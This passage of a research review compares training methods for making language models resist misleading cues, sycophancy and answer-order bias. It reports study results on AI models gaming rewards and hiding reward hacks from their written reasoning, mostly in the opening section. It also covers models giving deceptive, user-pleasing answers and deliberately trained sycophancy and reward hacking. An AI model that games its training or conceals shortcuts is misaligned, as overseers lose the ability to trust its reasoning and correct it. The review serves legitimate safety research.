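Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a similar loss of openness in a small reinforcement learning run, separate from any production model. In that run, pressure against reward hacking (scoring well through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended) also affected the written reasoning.

In the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), solution features associated with hacking became 26 percent more common during training, while words about hacking became 61 percent less common. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end. If the number of hacks rose in proportion to the features, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1).

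In a comparable run without visibility of the model's thoughts, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change. Shortcuts in training tasks differ from users' hints, and BCT uses no such penalty. But both kinds of training act directly on the text of the reasoning, and in both cases the text became a worse guide to what the model was doing.

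### Correct cues lose their influence too

The comparison of training methods by Gupta and colleagues, described earlier, also tested whether consistency training teaches models to weigh cues. Besides BCT and ACT, it covered RMCT and attention consistency training (AttCT). AttCT's loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between a head's attention over the question with the cue and without it. For two such distributions a and b with average m, this is

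JS(a, b) = ½ Σ a ln(a/m) + ½ Σ b ln(b/m)

averaged over heads and positions. It is 0 when the distributions are identical. If a head split its attention equally between two words without the cue and 90 to 10 with it, the divergence would be about 0.10.

The table shows, in percentage points, how much each method reduced Llama's tendency to switch from a correct answer to a wrong one suggested by a cue.

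| Method | What it compares | Trained cue | Held-out cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | Response text | 20 | 0 |
| ACT | Activations | 32 | 10 |
| AttCT | Attention | 28 | 7 |
| RMCT | Rate of choosing the cued option | 51 | 23 |

RMCT also had the largest reduction on Gemma's held-out cues, although much of that lead came from the preference for the letter D described earlier.

Gupta and colleagues then took questions that the models answered wrongly without a cue, and added a cue towards either the correct option or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of cue on more than half of these questions. Training reduced both rates by about the same amount. Across the four methods, the reduction for correct cues ranged from 2 points smaller to 7 points larger than the reduction for wrong cues.

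The usual comparison uses different questions for the two kinds of cue, because a wrong cue can only do harm on questions the model answered correctly without it, and a correct cue can only help on questions the model answered incorrectly. Models tend to follow any cue more readily on the questions they answered incorrectly. This test removes that difference by using the same questions for both kinds of cue.

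### Why the training removes both

Every one of these methods reaches its lowest loss when the model responds to the cued prompt exactly as it would to the clean one. BCT then reproduces the distribution of clean answers, ACT the clean activations and AttCT the clean attention, while RMCT makes the two rates equal. For the answers, this means

P(correct | cue towards correct option) = P(correct | clean prompt) = P(correct | cue towards wrong option)

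The first equality removes the benefit of correct cues, and the second removes the harm of wrong ones. A method can reach its minimum only if both hold.

Including correct cues in the training data does not solve this problem. Of the 1,213 training questions, 239 had a cue towards the correct option. For these, BCT trained each model to give the answer it had given without the cue. That answer disagreed with the cue on 144 of the questions for Gemma and 114 for Llama, so those examples taught the models to reject a correct cue.

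The result is weaker evidence that consistency training leaves models unable to judge cues, because these cues gave them little to judge by. With K options instead of two, the multiplier in the earlier version of Bayes' rule becomes

r × (K − 1) / (1 − r)

The training cues were right about 20 percent of the time. With four options, the multiplier is 0.2 × 3 / 0.8 = 0.75, so a model that weighed the cues correctly would treat them as very slight evidence against the suggested option. It would behave almost the same as a model that had learned to ignore cues altogether. A test with sources of clearly different reliability would show whether the models can still tell reliable sources from unreliable ones.

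### Targets that sometimes follow the cue

Gupta and colleagues also changed BCT's targets so that the model should sometimes follow the cue. In Bayes-BCT, they treated the cue as right with a fixed probability r and drew each target from

P(option) ∝ P(option | clean prompt) × L

where L is r for the cued option and (1 − r)/(K − 1) for each of the others. Suppose the model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 20, 60, 10 and 10 percent on the clean prompt, and the cue names A. With r = 0.8, A's probability rises to 75 percent and B's drops to 19. If B is correct, the target will usually be wrong.

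Gold-gated BCT uses the correct answers instead. It keeps the model's clean answer if that is right, replaces a wrong clean answer with the cue's answer if the cue is right, and drops all other questions. The targets are always correct, but unlike BCT, the method needs an answer key.

Neither Bayes-BCT nor gold-gated BCT made the models selective about which cues they followed. On Gemma, correct cues kept more of their influence with both methods than with BCT, but so did wrong cues. Gupta and colleagues wanted the loss of helpful influence to be at most half the loss of harmful influence. Instead, it was 1.26 times the harmful loss with BCT, 1.45 times with Bayes-BCT and 1.06 times with gold-gated BCT. On Llama, neither new method clearly reduced harmful cue-following when averaged over cue positions.

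The failure of Bayes-BCT is unsurprising, since its targets assumed that the cues were right 80 percent of the time, and they were right only about 20 percent of the time. Gold-gated BCT is the better test, because a model could lower its loss by keeping its own answer when it is confident and following the cue when it is not. But for Gemma, a correct cue changed a wrong answer on only 144 questions, and a larger set might work better.

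### The old route stays in use

A model that had learned to judge whether a hint is good evidence would probably treat it much the same before the question as after the answer options. Yet, as described earlier, training with cues before the question helped much less when cues came after the options. The exception was RMCT on Llama, where the share of harmful cue-following removed was only 23 percentage points lower for cues after the options, compared with at least 83 for the other methods.

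Placing BCT's training cues at four different positions made the training effective against cues at the end of the prompt in both models. On Llama, it also halved the benefit for cues at the beginning, and correct cues still lost as much influence as wrong ones. More varied training can therefore make a model resist cues in more positions without making it more selective about which cues it resists.

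Gupta and colleagues tested whether the cues that still worked after training acted through the same attention heads as before. Resetting those heads to their clean-prompt outputs, as in the earlier experiments, corrected 60 to 91 percent of the remaining cue-induced errors, while resetting randomly chosen heads in the same layers corrected at most 12 percent. This suggests that training had not removed the original mechanism.

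To locate the change, they copied the attention weights from one group of layers in a trained model into the original model. For ACT and AttCT, copying either of the two groups before the heads reproduced 49 to 73 percent of the corrected answers, while copying the layers after the heads reproduced at most 8 percent. These methods seem to reduce how much of the cue reaches the heads but leave the heads able to carry it. The swap could not locate RMCT's effect, because RMCT also changed weights outside the attention layers.

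The models in these experiments answered immediately, so the results do not show whether a chain of thought would let a trained model judge cues better. Gupta and colleagues scored 27 outcomes against their written predictions, and only 14 matched. Those 14 included the two most relevant outcomes: every method reduced the influence of correct cues, and the same heads still carried the remaining errors on Llama.

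### Reasoning models that stop reading the context

Experiments on larger reasoning models found that the damage can extend well beyond hints. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna (2026) trained QwQ-32B and a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Most of their prompts included both an instruction to agree with the user and a false belief stated by the user. They took questions that the models had answered correctly without this pressure and trained the models to give the same reasoning and answers under it. This is in effect BCT with a system prompt as part of the cue.

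They also developed an alternative, pressure-aware counterfactual training (PACT), which adds a short passage to the start of the saved reasoning in which the model acknowledges the instruction and the user's belief and resolves to answer on the merits. PACT also trains the model on its own earlier responses to harmless system prompts, such as requests to keep a secret or use a certain format.

| Measure | QwQ: original → BCT-style → PACT | R1: original → BCT-style → PACT |
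|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers under pressure | 66.6 → 0.7 → 1.0% | 50.4 → 2.5 → 2.5% |
| Reasoning under pressure that mentions the user | 99.8 → 34 → 99.4% | 91.1 → 14 → 97.8% |
| Harmless system instructions followed | 94.2 → 74.8 → 93.6% | 82.4 → 54.8 → 81.4% |
| Secrets kept, out of 30 | 27 → 2 → 28 | 28 → 2 → 25 |
| Agreement with a user who is right | 91.5 → 76.3 → 77.0% | 88.9 → 50.0 → 52.8% |

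The BCT-style training nearly eliminated deceptive answers, so the drop in mentions of the user is not by itself evidence of concealment. The other losses show that the models had stopped using much of their context, which Tang and Khanna call context blindness. QwQ's compliance with an instruction never to use commas fell from 100 percent before training to 20 percent afterwards. Scores on MMLU and a mathematics test barely changed, because those questions come without a system prompt.

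PACT avoided most of the damage, but only with both additions. With only the acknowledgment, QwQ mentioned the user again but kept just 9 of 30 secrets. With only the harmless prompts, it kept 26 secrets but mentioned the user in 40 percent of its reasoning.

The rate of mentions after PACT is high, but the acknowledgments come from a few stock phrases that the researchers wrote. A model might repeat that it will answer on the merits even when the pressure changes its answer. Each model gave only three deceptive answers on the test questions after PACT, too few to check whether this happens.

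The old behavior remained easy to restore, as with the attention heads in the smaller models. After ten fine-tuning steps on deceptive examples, the share of answers flagged as deceptive by an automatic check rose from 1.1 to 65.2 percent for the BCT-style QwQ and from 2.9 to 59.3 percent for PACT. Fine-tuning the BCT-style QwQ for a hundred steps on honest answers to related questions had almost no effect.

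### Models that are already sycophantic

The earlier finding that consistency training can make sycophantic models worse, from *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, is based on models that researchers had deliberately made sycophantic. They fine-tuned the models on conversations in which the user always gave the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirmed it. The models then also confirmed wrong answers.

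ACT raised the rate of such confirmations by 18.8 points on average and lowered it in only 2 of 20 runs. BCT raised it by 10.0 points on average but lowered it in 7 of 20 runs, so the direction of its effect is uncertain. Both methods reduced reward hacking, another fault that the researchers had trained into models, by 55 points with ACT and 49 with BCT.

According to the paper, these models' responses to clean prompts often contained the sycophantic behavior, which the training then reinforced. Ordinary assistants' responses to clean prompts are usually sound. This explanation fits how the methods work, but it doesn't fully account for the results on this task, because a clean prompt that only asks for the divisor contains no proposal for the model to confirm. The models may have learned a general habit of approval that appears even without a proposal, but showing this would require examples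 of their responses to clean prompts.

The starting model also affected the results of the study's other methods, which train a model on its own selected or revised answers. These methods increased sycophancy by 19.8 points in base versions of Llama 3.1 but barely changed it in versions already trained as assistants. Developers should therefore test a model on clean prompts before using its answers as training targets.

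### When ignoring cues is the right policy

For some uses, a model loses nothing of value by ignoring correct suggestions. Suppose a model grades answers by choosing between two verdicts, and it and a human reviewer are each right 80 percent of the time, with independent errors. When they agree, the odds that they are right are (80/20)² = 16 to 1, or a 94 percent chance. If the grader copies the reviewer, their agreement adds no information, and the chance remains 80 percent. A grader should therefore disregard the reviewer's opinion even when it is correct.

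A grader trained to ignore context might ignore the marking rules as well as the opinion, so developers would have to test how it responds to each.

An assistant that answers questions has more reason to use what the user knows. Tang and Khanna's models agreed less often with correct users after PACT. On questions QwQ could answer on its own, its agreement with correct users fell from 95 to 91 percent, while on questions it could not, agreement fell from 82 to 30 percent. Tang and Khanna argue that this reflects a change of policy, not a failure to read the context. Because the model cannot tell correct suggestions from false ones on questions it can't answer, they consider it reasonable for the model not to defer.

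The reported figures suggest that the original QwQ could tell correct suggestions from false ones to some extent. On questions it could not answer alone, it accepted 82 percent of correct suggestions and 58 percent of false ones. After PACT, it accepted 30 percent of correct suggestions and 4 percent of false ones. The model became much better at rejecting false suggestions, but it also rejected most of the correct ones on questions where it needed help.

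## Rewards that make cues useless and answers stable

Consistency training takes its target from the model's own answers, so it cannot teach a model when a suggestion is right. For option order, BCT also lacks a clean prompt to learn from. If researchers have an answer key, they can use reinforcement learning to reward correct answers instead. But rewarding correctness does not by itself protect against cues. In the experiments on saved model versions described earlier, cues usually had more effect after such training. The result depends largely on which cues the training prompts contain and how often those cues are right.

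### When following a cue earns nothing

Epistemic Independence Training (EIT), which Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, developed for models that judge answers, makes the cue worthless as a guide. Every training question has two options and a claim such as "90% of people believe option X is better". The claim favors the correct option half the time. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a model that always follows the claim earns on average

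½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5

which is no more than it would earn by guessing. Always opposing the claim also earns 0.5. A model that ignores the claim and knows the answer to 80 percent of the questions earns about 0.8 or more, so knowledge pays and the cue doesn't.

As with BCT, training only on wrong cues could teach a model to avoid whatever answer a cue suggests. When the researchers trained a model this way, its accuracy on questions with correct cues fell by about 20 percent.

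The full reward also depends on whether the cue was right:

| Model's answer | Cue is wrong | Cue is right |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 1 |
| Wrong | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 0 − 0.3 = −0.3 |

The reward increases by another 0.1 if the response follows the required step-by-step format. It drops by 0.5 if the model follows a wrong cue. There is no bonus for agreeing with a correct cue, because that could teach the model to agree every time.

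With these rewards, the best policy is to lean slightly against the cue, although Wang and colleagues argue that it is to ignore the cue entirely. Always following the cue now earns ½ × 1 + ½ × (−0.5) = 0.25 on average, and always opposing it earns ½ × 1.5 + ½ × (−0.3) = 0.6. If the model gives the cued option a probability q of being correct, choosing that option earns 1.5q − 0.5 on average, and choosing the other earns 1.5 − 1.8q. The model should therefore choose the cued option only when q is above about 0.61.

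Whether training produces this lean depends on how the algorithm scales scores. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to the same prompt, here eight, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The usual version also divides each response's difference from the average by the spread of the group's scores. This would largely cancel the lean, but the formula for EIT omits it.

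Without the part of the reward that depends on the cue, robustness to wrong cues fell by roughly 15 percent in this experiment, so balanced cues alone were not enough.

### Results in new subjects

The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on 4,637 questions about mathematics, physics, law and chemistry from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and tested the models on 432 questions about biology, computer science, economics and health. The only cues in training were claims of majority support, while the tests also included claims of expert support and irrelevant remarks about a person's hobbies or habits.

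They compared EIT with instructions to resist the bias and with supervised fine-tuning on correct reasoning for prompts with cues. The table gives the 4B model's test set accuracy in percent.

| Method | No cue | Correct majority | Wrong majority | Correct authority | Wrong authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.0 | 83.8 | 70.1 | 82.5 | 73.1 |
| Instructions | 75.4 | 73.4 | 64.9 | 81.2 | 65.6 |
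| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0 | 85.2 | 80.5 | 85.9 | 74.2 |
| EIT | 84.4 | 91.9 | 83.3 | 87.9 | 75.6 |

When the prompt claimed that a majority supported a wrong answer, EIT raised accuracy from 70.1 to 83.3 percent. The larger Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, without this training, reached only 72.5 and 75.2 percent. Supervised fine-tuning came close to EIT, at 80.5 percent.

Accuracy without a cue also rose by 7.4 points, so part of the gain is unrelated to cues. Comparing each result with the same model's accuracy without a cue separates the two effects. A wrong majority claim lowered the 4B model's accuracy by 6.9 points before EIT and by 1.1 points after it. A wrong authority claim lowered it by 3.9 points before and 8.8 after, so the model's resistance to majorities did not clearly carry over to experts. It did carry over in the 1.7B model, where the drop from a wrong authority claim shrank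 from 13.9 to 4.6 points.

The largest improvement that Wang and colleagues report is probably overstated. With irrelevant remarks, the 4B model's accuracy rose from 45.9 to 85.0 percent on the test set. The original model's four results for these remarks match those for the validation set almost digit for digit, although the validation set has different questions, so one of the two tables probably contains a copying error. In a separate test with ten options per question, the original model kept its answer in 91.4 percent of cases despite such remarks, so the remarks may never have had a large effect.

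The supervised baseline was also uneven. It lowered the 1.7B model's accuracy on questions without a cue from 84.3 to 52.1 percent, barely better than guessing between two options, so beating it at that size is weak evidence for EIT.

The methods differed more clearly in their written reasoning. In a sample of 50 responses per method, 89 percent of the fine-tuned model's responses included statements about thinking independently, but only 12 percent checked the answer by calculation or logical steps. In one response, the model wrote that it should not let authority influence its judgment, then chose the option the authority had recommended, without working through any of the physics. After EIT, 91 percent of responses checked the answer by calculation or logical steps, and 78 percent acknowledged the cue and gave a reason for rejecting it. BCT, by contrast, made models mention cues less often.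 The EIT reward is based on the answer and the format, so, as with RMCT, discussing a cue does not lower the reward.

### The preference for the first slot

EIT did not solve order bias. The researchers measured accuracy with the correct answer listed first and then with it listed second. The validation questions come from the subjects used in training, and the test questions come from new subjects.

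| Model and questions | Original, first / second | Supervised fine-tuning | EIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, validation | 93.5 / 33.3 | 54.2 / 54.2 | 86.9 / 45.9 |
| 1.7B, test | 79.5 / 59.1 | 57.8 / 57.8 | 88.7 / 56.8 |
| 4B, validation | 92.3 / 41.0 | 73.6 / 73.6 | 87.8 / 63.0 |
| 4B, test | 93.2 / 47.7 | 75.0 / 75.0 | 90.4 / 40.9 |

On the validation questions, EIT narrowed the 4B model's gap from 51 to 25 points. On the test questions, the gap grew from 46 to 50 points, and the 1.7B model's gap also grew. The test sample may have been very small, since all the second-slot percentages for the original and EIT models fit a total of 44 questions. If so, the 4B model's drop from 47.7 to 40.9 percent is a difference of three questions. A large order bias clearly remained after EIT, but the data do not show that EIT made it worse.

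If correct answers are evenly split between the slots, always picking the first slot when unsure earns as much reward as guessing at random, so the reward gives a model little reason to lose a bias toward the first slot.

For supervised fine-tuning, the reported accuracies in the two slots match to the last digit in all four comparisons, and so do the shares of unchanged answers. Someone probably entered one combined figure in both columns, since four separate gaps of exactly zero are less likely, so fine-tuning may not have closed the gap completely. Its accuracy on the 4B test is 75.0 percent, higher than EIT's average of 65.7 percent, but on validation it is slightly lower than EIT's average.

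### Correct cues and more than two options

Correct majority claims raised the 4B model's accuracy by 6.8 points before EIT and by 7.5 points after it, even though wrong claims lost most of their effect. This is more encouraging than the results for consistency training, which weakened the effect of correct cues about as much as that of wrong ones. However, it rests on differences of a few points in one model. Correct claims did not help the 1.7B model before or after training.

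Wang and colleagues also tested whether EIT makes models too skeptical of genuine experts. A correct expert claim raised accuracy by 7.3 points in the original model and by 12.7 after EIT. They conclude that the model learned to verify claims. But after EIT, wrong expert claims also lowered the 4B model's accuracy further below its no-cue level, so it may simply have followed experts more.

A cue that is right half the time is uninformative only when there are two options. With four options, it triples the odds of the cued option, by the version of Bayes' rule given earlier. A model that otherwise does no better than chance would be right 50 percent of the time by following the cue, compared with 25 percent by guessing at random.

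The penalty in EIT's reward would not fix this. With four options and a cue that is right half the time, a model that doesn't know the answer gets an average reward of 0.25 by following the cue, about 0.14 by guessing among all four options, and 0.10 by guessing among the other three. Training would therefore teach it to follow the cue when unsure. A cue carries no information only if it is right as often as a random guess, which is 25 percent of the time with four options.

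EIT trained on questions with two options, so its cues were balanced correctly. On questions with ten options, the share of the 4B model's answers that stayed the same under a wrong authority claim rose from 37.5 to 50.8 percent with EIT, so about half still changed.

Training with uninformative cues also gives the model no practice at using informative ones. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) instead gives separate rewards for resisting pressure and for responding to evidence. Each question comes with two contexts that support opposite answers, and with authority claims of different strengths. The model should keep its answer when only the authority claim changes and switch when the evidence changes. A model that ignored the whole context would fail to switch.

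### Rewarding correct answers in every order

To train against order bias, researchers can present the same question in several orders and use the correct answer as a target that doesn't depend on any of them. Dual Group Advantage Optimization (DGAO), from Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Order Fairness*, does this for documents and worked examples placed before a question. The model answers each question in eight random orders, earning 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each answer then gets the score

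score = α × (average for this question − average for the batch) + (1 − α) × (reward for this answer − average for this question)

and training reinforces answers with high scores, after scaling them across the batch. The first term favors questions that the model answers correctly in most orders. The second favors correct answers over wrong ones to the same question. Giving the same wrong answer eight times earns nothing, so the model can't score well through consistency alone.

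At the default setting of α = 0.5, however, the question's average cancels out and leaves

score = 0.5 × (reward for this answer − average for the batch)

A correct answer then gets the same score whether the model was right in all eight orders or only one, so DGAO's default has no separate reward for stability. But unlike GRPO, which gives no signal when all the answers to a question are correct, DGAO keeps reinforcing those answers, which may help make them stable.

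Stability increases the reward only when α is above 0.5, and setting α too high penalizes correct answers. Suppose the model gets one question in a batch right in all eight orders and the only other question right in four, so the batch average is 0.75. With α = 0.8, a correct answer to the less stable question scores 0.8 × (0.5 − 0.75) + 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = −0.1, so training discourages it. In line with this, raising α from 0.5 to 0.8 increased consistency on one set of questions from 84.7 to 87.5 percent but lowered accuracy from 62.5 to 59.8 percent.

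Chu and colleagues measure consistency as the share of a question's eight answers that match the most common answer. Their overconfidence rate is the share that match the most common wrong answer. If a model asked for Australia's capital answers Canberra five times, Sydney twice and Perth once, its consistency is 5/8, or 62.5 percent, and its overconfidence is 2/8, or 25 percent. The table gives accuracy, consistency and overconfidence for Llama 3.2 3B, in percent.

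| Training | SearchQA (documents) | SQuAD v2 (documents) | GSM8K (mathematics examples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, one order | 58.7 / 81.2 / 25.9 | 73.7 / 89.0 / 18.5 | 22.9 / 56.8 / 37.6 |
| Fine-tuning, eight orders | 56.3 / 86.5 / 33.5 | 58.1 / 82.6 / 29.2 | 14.4 / 58.0 / 46.9 |
| DGAO | 62.5 / 84.7 / 25.4 | 75.4 / 89.6 / 17.6 | 23.2 / 58.5 / 34.7 |

Fine-tuning on eight orders often made the model more consistent but less accurate, because it repeated the same wrong answer more often. DGAO improved accuracy in all 15 combinations of three small models and five datasets. It improved consistency in 14, but by more than one point in only five. Correct answers to the same question agree, so some of that rise would follow from higher accuracy alone. Training with DGAO took about four times as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning, but the trained model needs only one run per question,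 while rotating the options needs more than one.

*J4R* (2025) and *J1* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train judges on both orders of a pair of responses before DGAO, although DGAO's paper calls its method the first use of reinforcement learning against order sensitivity. *J1* also includes a judge that scores each response separately, so order cannot affect its scores. This judge gave correct verdicts in both orders more often than the one that compared pairs.

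Another method, which predates DGAO, rewards agreement directly. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents each multiple-choice question in five orders: the four rotations and one reversal. An answer earns +1 if it is correct and −1 if not, plus another +1 if it matches the most common choice across the orders and −1 if not. Small adjustments for length and format also apply. When most of the answers are wrong, a correct answer earns 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a wrong answer that agrees with the majority. The method therefore relies on the model being right more often than wrong.

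On one set of response pairs, Llama 3.1 8B chose the same response in both orders 25.2 percent of the time when it answered immediately and 68.2 percent of the time when it used a chain of thought. This rose to 80.6 percent after ordinary GRPO and 88.0 percent after the permutation-aware version, so most of the improvement came from reasoning and ordinary training.

Zheng and colleagues also changed the letter labels and the order separately after training. On a harder set of pairs, the choices stayed the same 79.0 percent of the time when only the labels changed, but 45.5 percent of the time when only the order changed. The remaining bias on those pairs therefore came mainly from order.

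### Teaching weak positions from strong ones

Pos2Distill, introduced by Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias*, uses an order in which the model already does well as the reference. For questions with an answer in one of 20 documents, that means putting the relevant document first. The model writes an answer to this prompt, and training then moves the document elsewhere and adjusts the model so that it assigns similar probabilities to each token of the same answer. The difference at each token is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

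KL = Σ P₀ ln(P₀ / P)

summed over all possible next tokens, where P₀ comes from the original model with the document first and P from the model in training with the document elsewhere. If P₀ gives the correct next token 90 percent and a wrong one 10 percent, while P gives them 40 and 60 percent, the divergence is about 0.55.

Matching probabilities suits this task because errors often begin at a single token. When the researchers corrected that token by hand, the model could usually continue to the right answer. Training also gives more weight to positions where the difference is larger, and an additional anchoring term preserves performance in the first position. The table shows how each part affected the accuracy of Qwen1.5-7B, by position of the relevant document.

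| Training | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6 | 57.3 | 56.9 | 57.3 | 60.9 |
| Fine-tuning on the reference answers | 61.7 | 58.7 | 58.9 | 59.9 | 61.9 |
| Matching probabilities | 61.7 | 64.3 | 65.6 | 66.4 | 67.6 |
| With more weight on harder positions | 64.5 | 66.5 | 67.8 | 67.3 | 67.4 |
| With anchoring (the full method) | 69.9 | 67.3 | 68.1 | 69.1 | 67.5 |

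The full method reduced the gap between the best and worst positions from 16.7 to 2.6 points. Most of the reduction came from improving the weak positions, though the first position lost 3.7 points. Fine-tuning on the reference answers also narrowed the gap, but mainly by making the first position worse.

A second version handles questions that require reasoning from two documents. The model writes a chain of thought with the two documents together at the end of the list, in the order they are needed. The researchers then fine-tune it to produce the same reasoning when the documents are elsewhere. This is close to BCT, with a favorable order in place of the clean prompt. Across 12 arrangements, the gap fell from 11.6 to 4.8 points for Qwen2.5-7B, whose average accuracy also rose, and from 4.4 to 3.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B.

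The approach does not transfer easily to the order of answer options. Putting a relevant document first helps the model find evidence, but the model still has to work out the answer. If a model favors option A, putting the correct option at A makes it choose correctly for the wrong reason. Its reasoning could then be a poor argument for a correct answer, and training would teach the model to repeat that argument when the options are in other orders.

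### What researchers need to know in advance

These methods differ from consistency training mainly in how much researchers must know about each training question.

| Method | Target | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| BCT | The model's answer without the cue | A clean prompt |
| RMCT | The model's own rate of giving an answer | A clean prompt or several versions of the prompt |
| EIT | The correct answer | An answer key, and how often the cues are right |
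| DGAO | The correct answer in every order | An answer key |
| Permutation-aware GRPO | The correct answer, and agreement across orders | An answer key |
| Pos2Distill | The model's answer in a favorable order | Which documents contain the evidence |

Pos2Distill doesn't need an answer key, but it does need to know which document holds the answer, which is almost as demanding. It also copies any mistakes the model makes when the documents are in the favorable order. Qwen1.5-7B got about a quarter of its answers wrong even with the relevant document first.

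An answer key lets training correct errors unrelated to bias, which is why EIT and DGAO could raise accuracy while BCT could not be expected to. But an answer key does not guarantee that a model will learn which cues to trust. The version of BCT that Gupta and colleagues trained only on correct targets did not become selective either.

Many of the questions where order matters most, such as choices between investment portfolios, have no answer key. RMCT does not need one, but Imran and colleagues did not test it on order bias.
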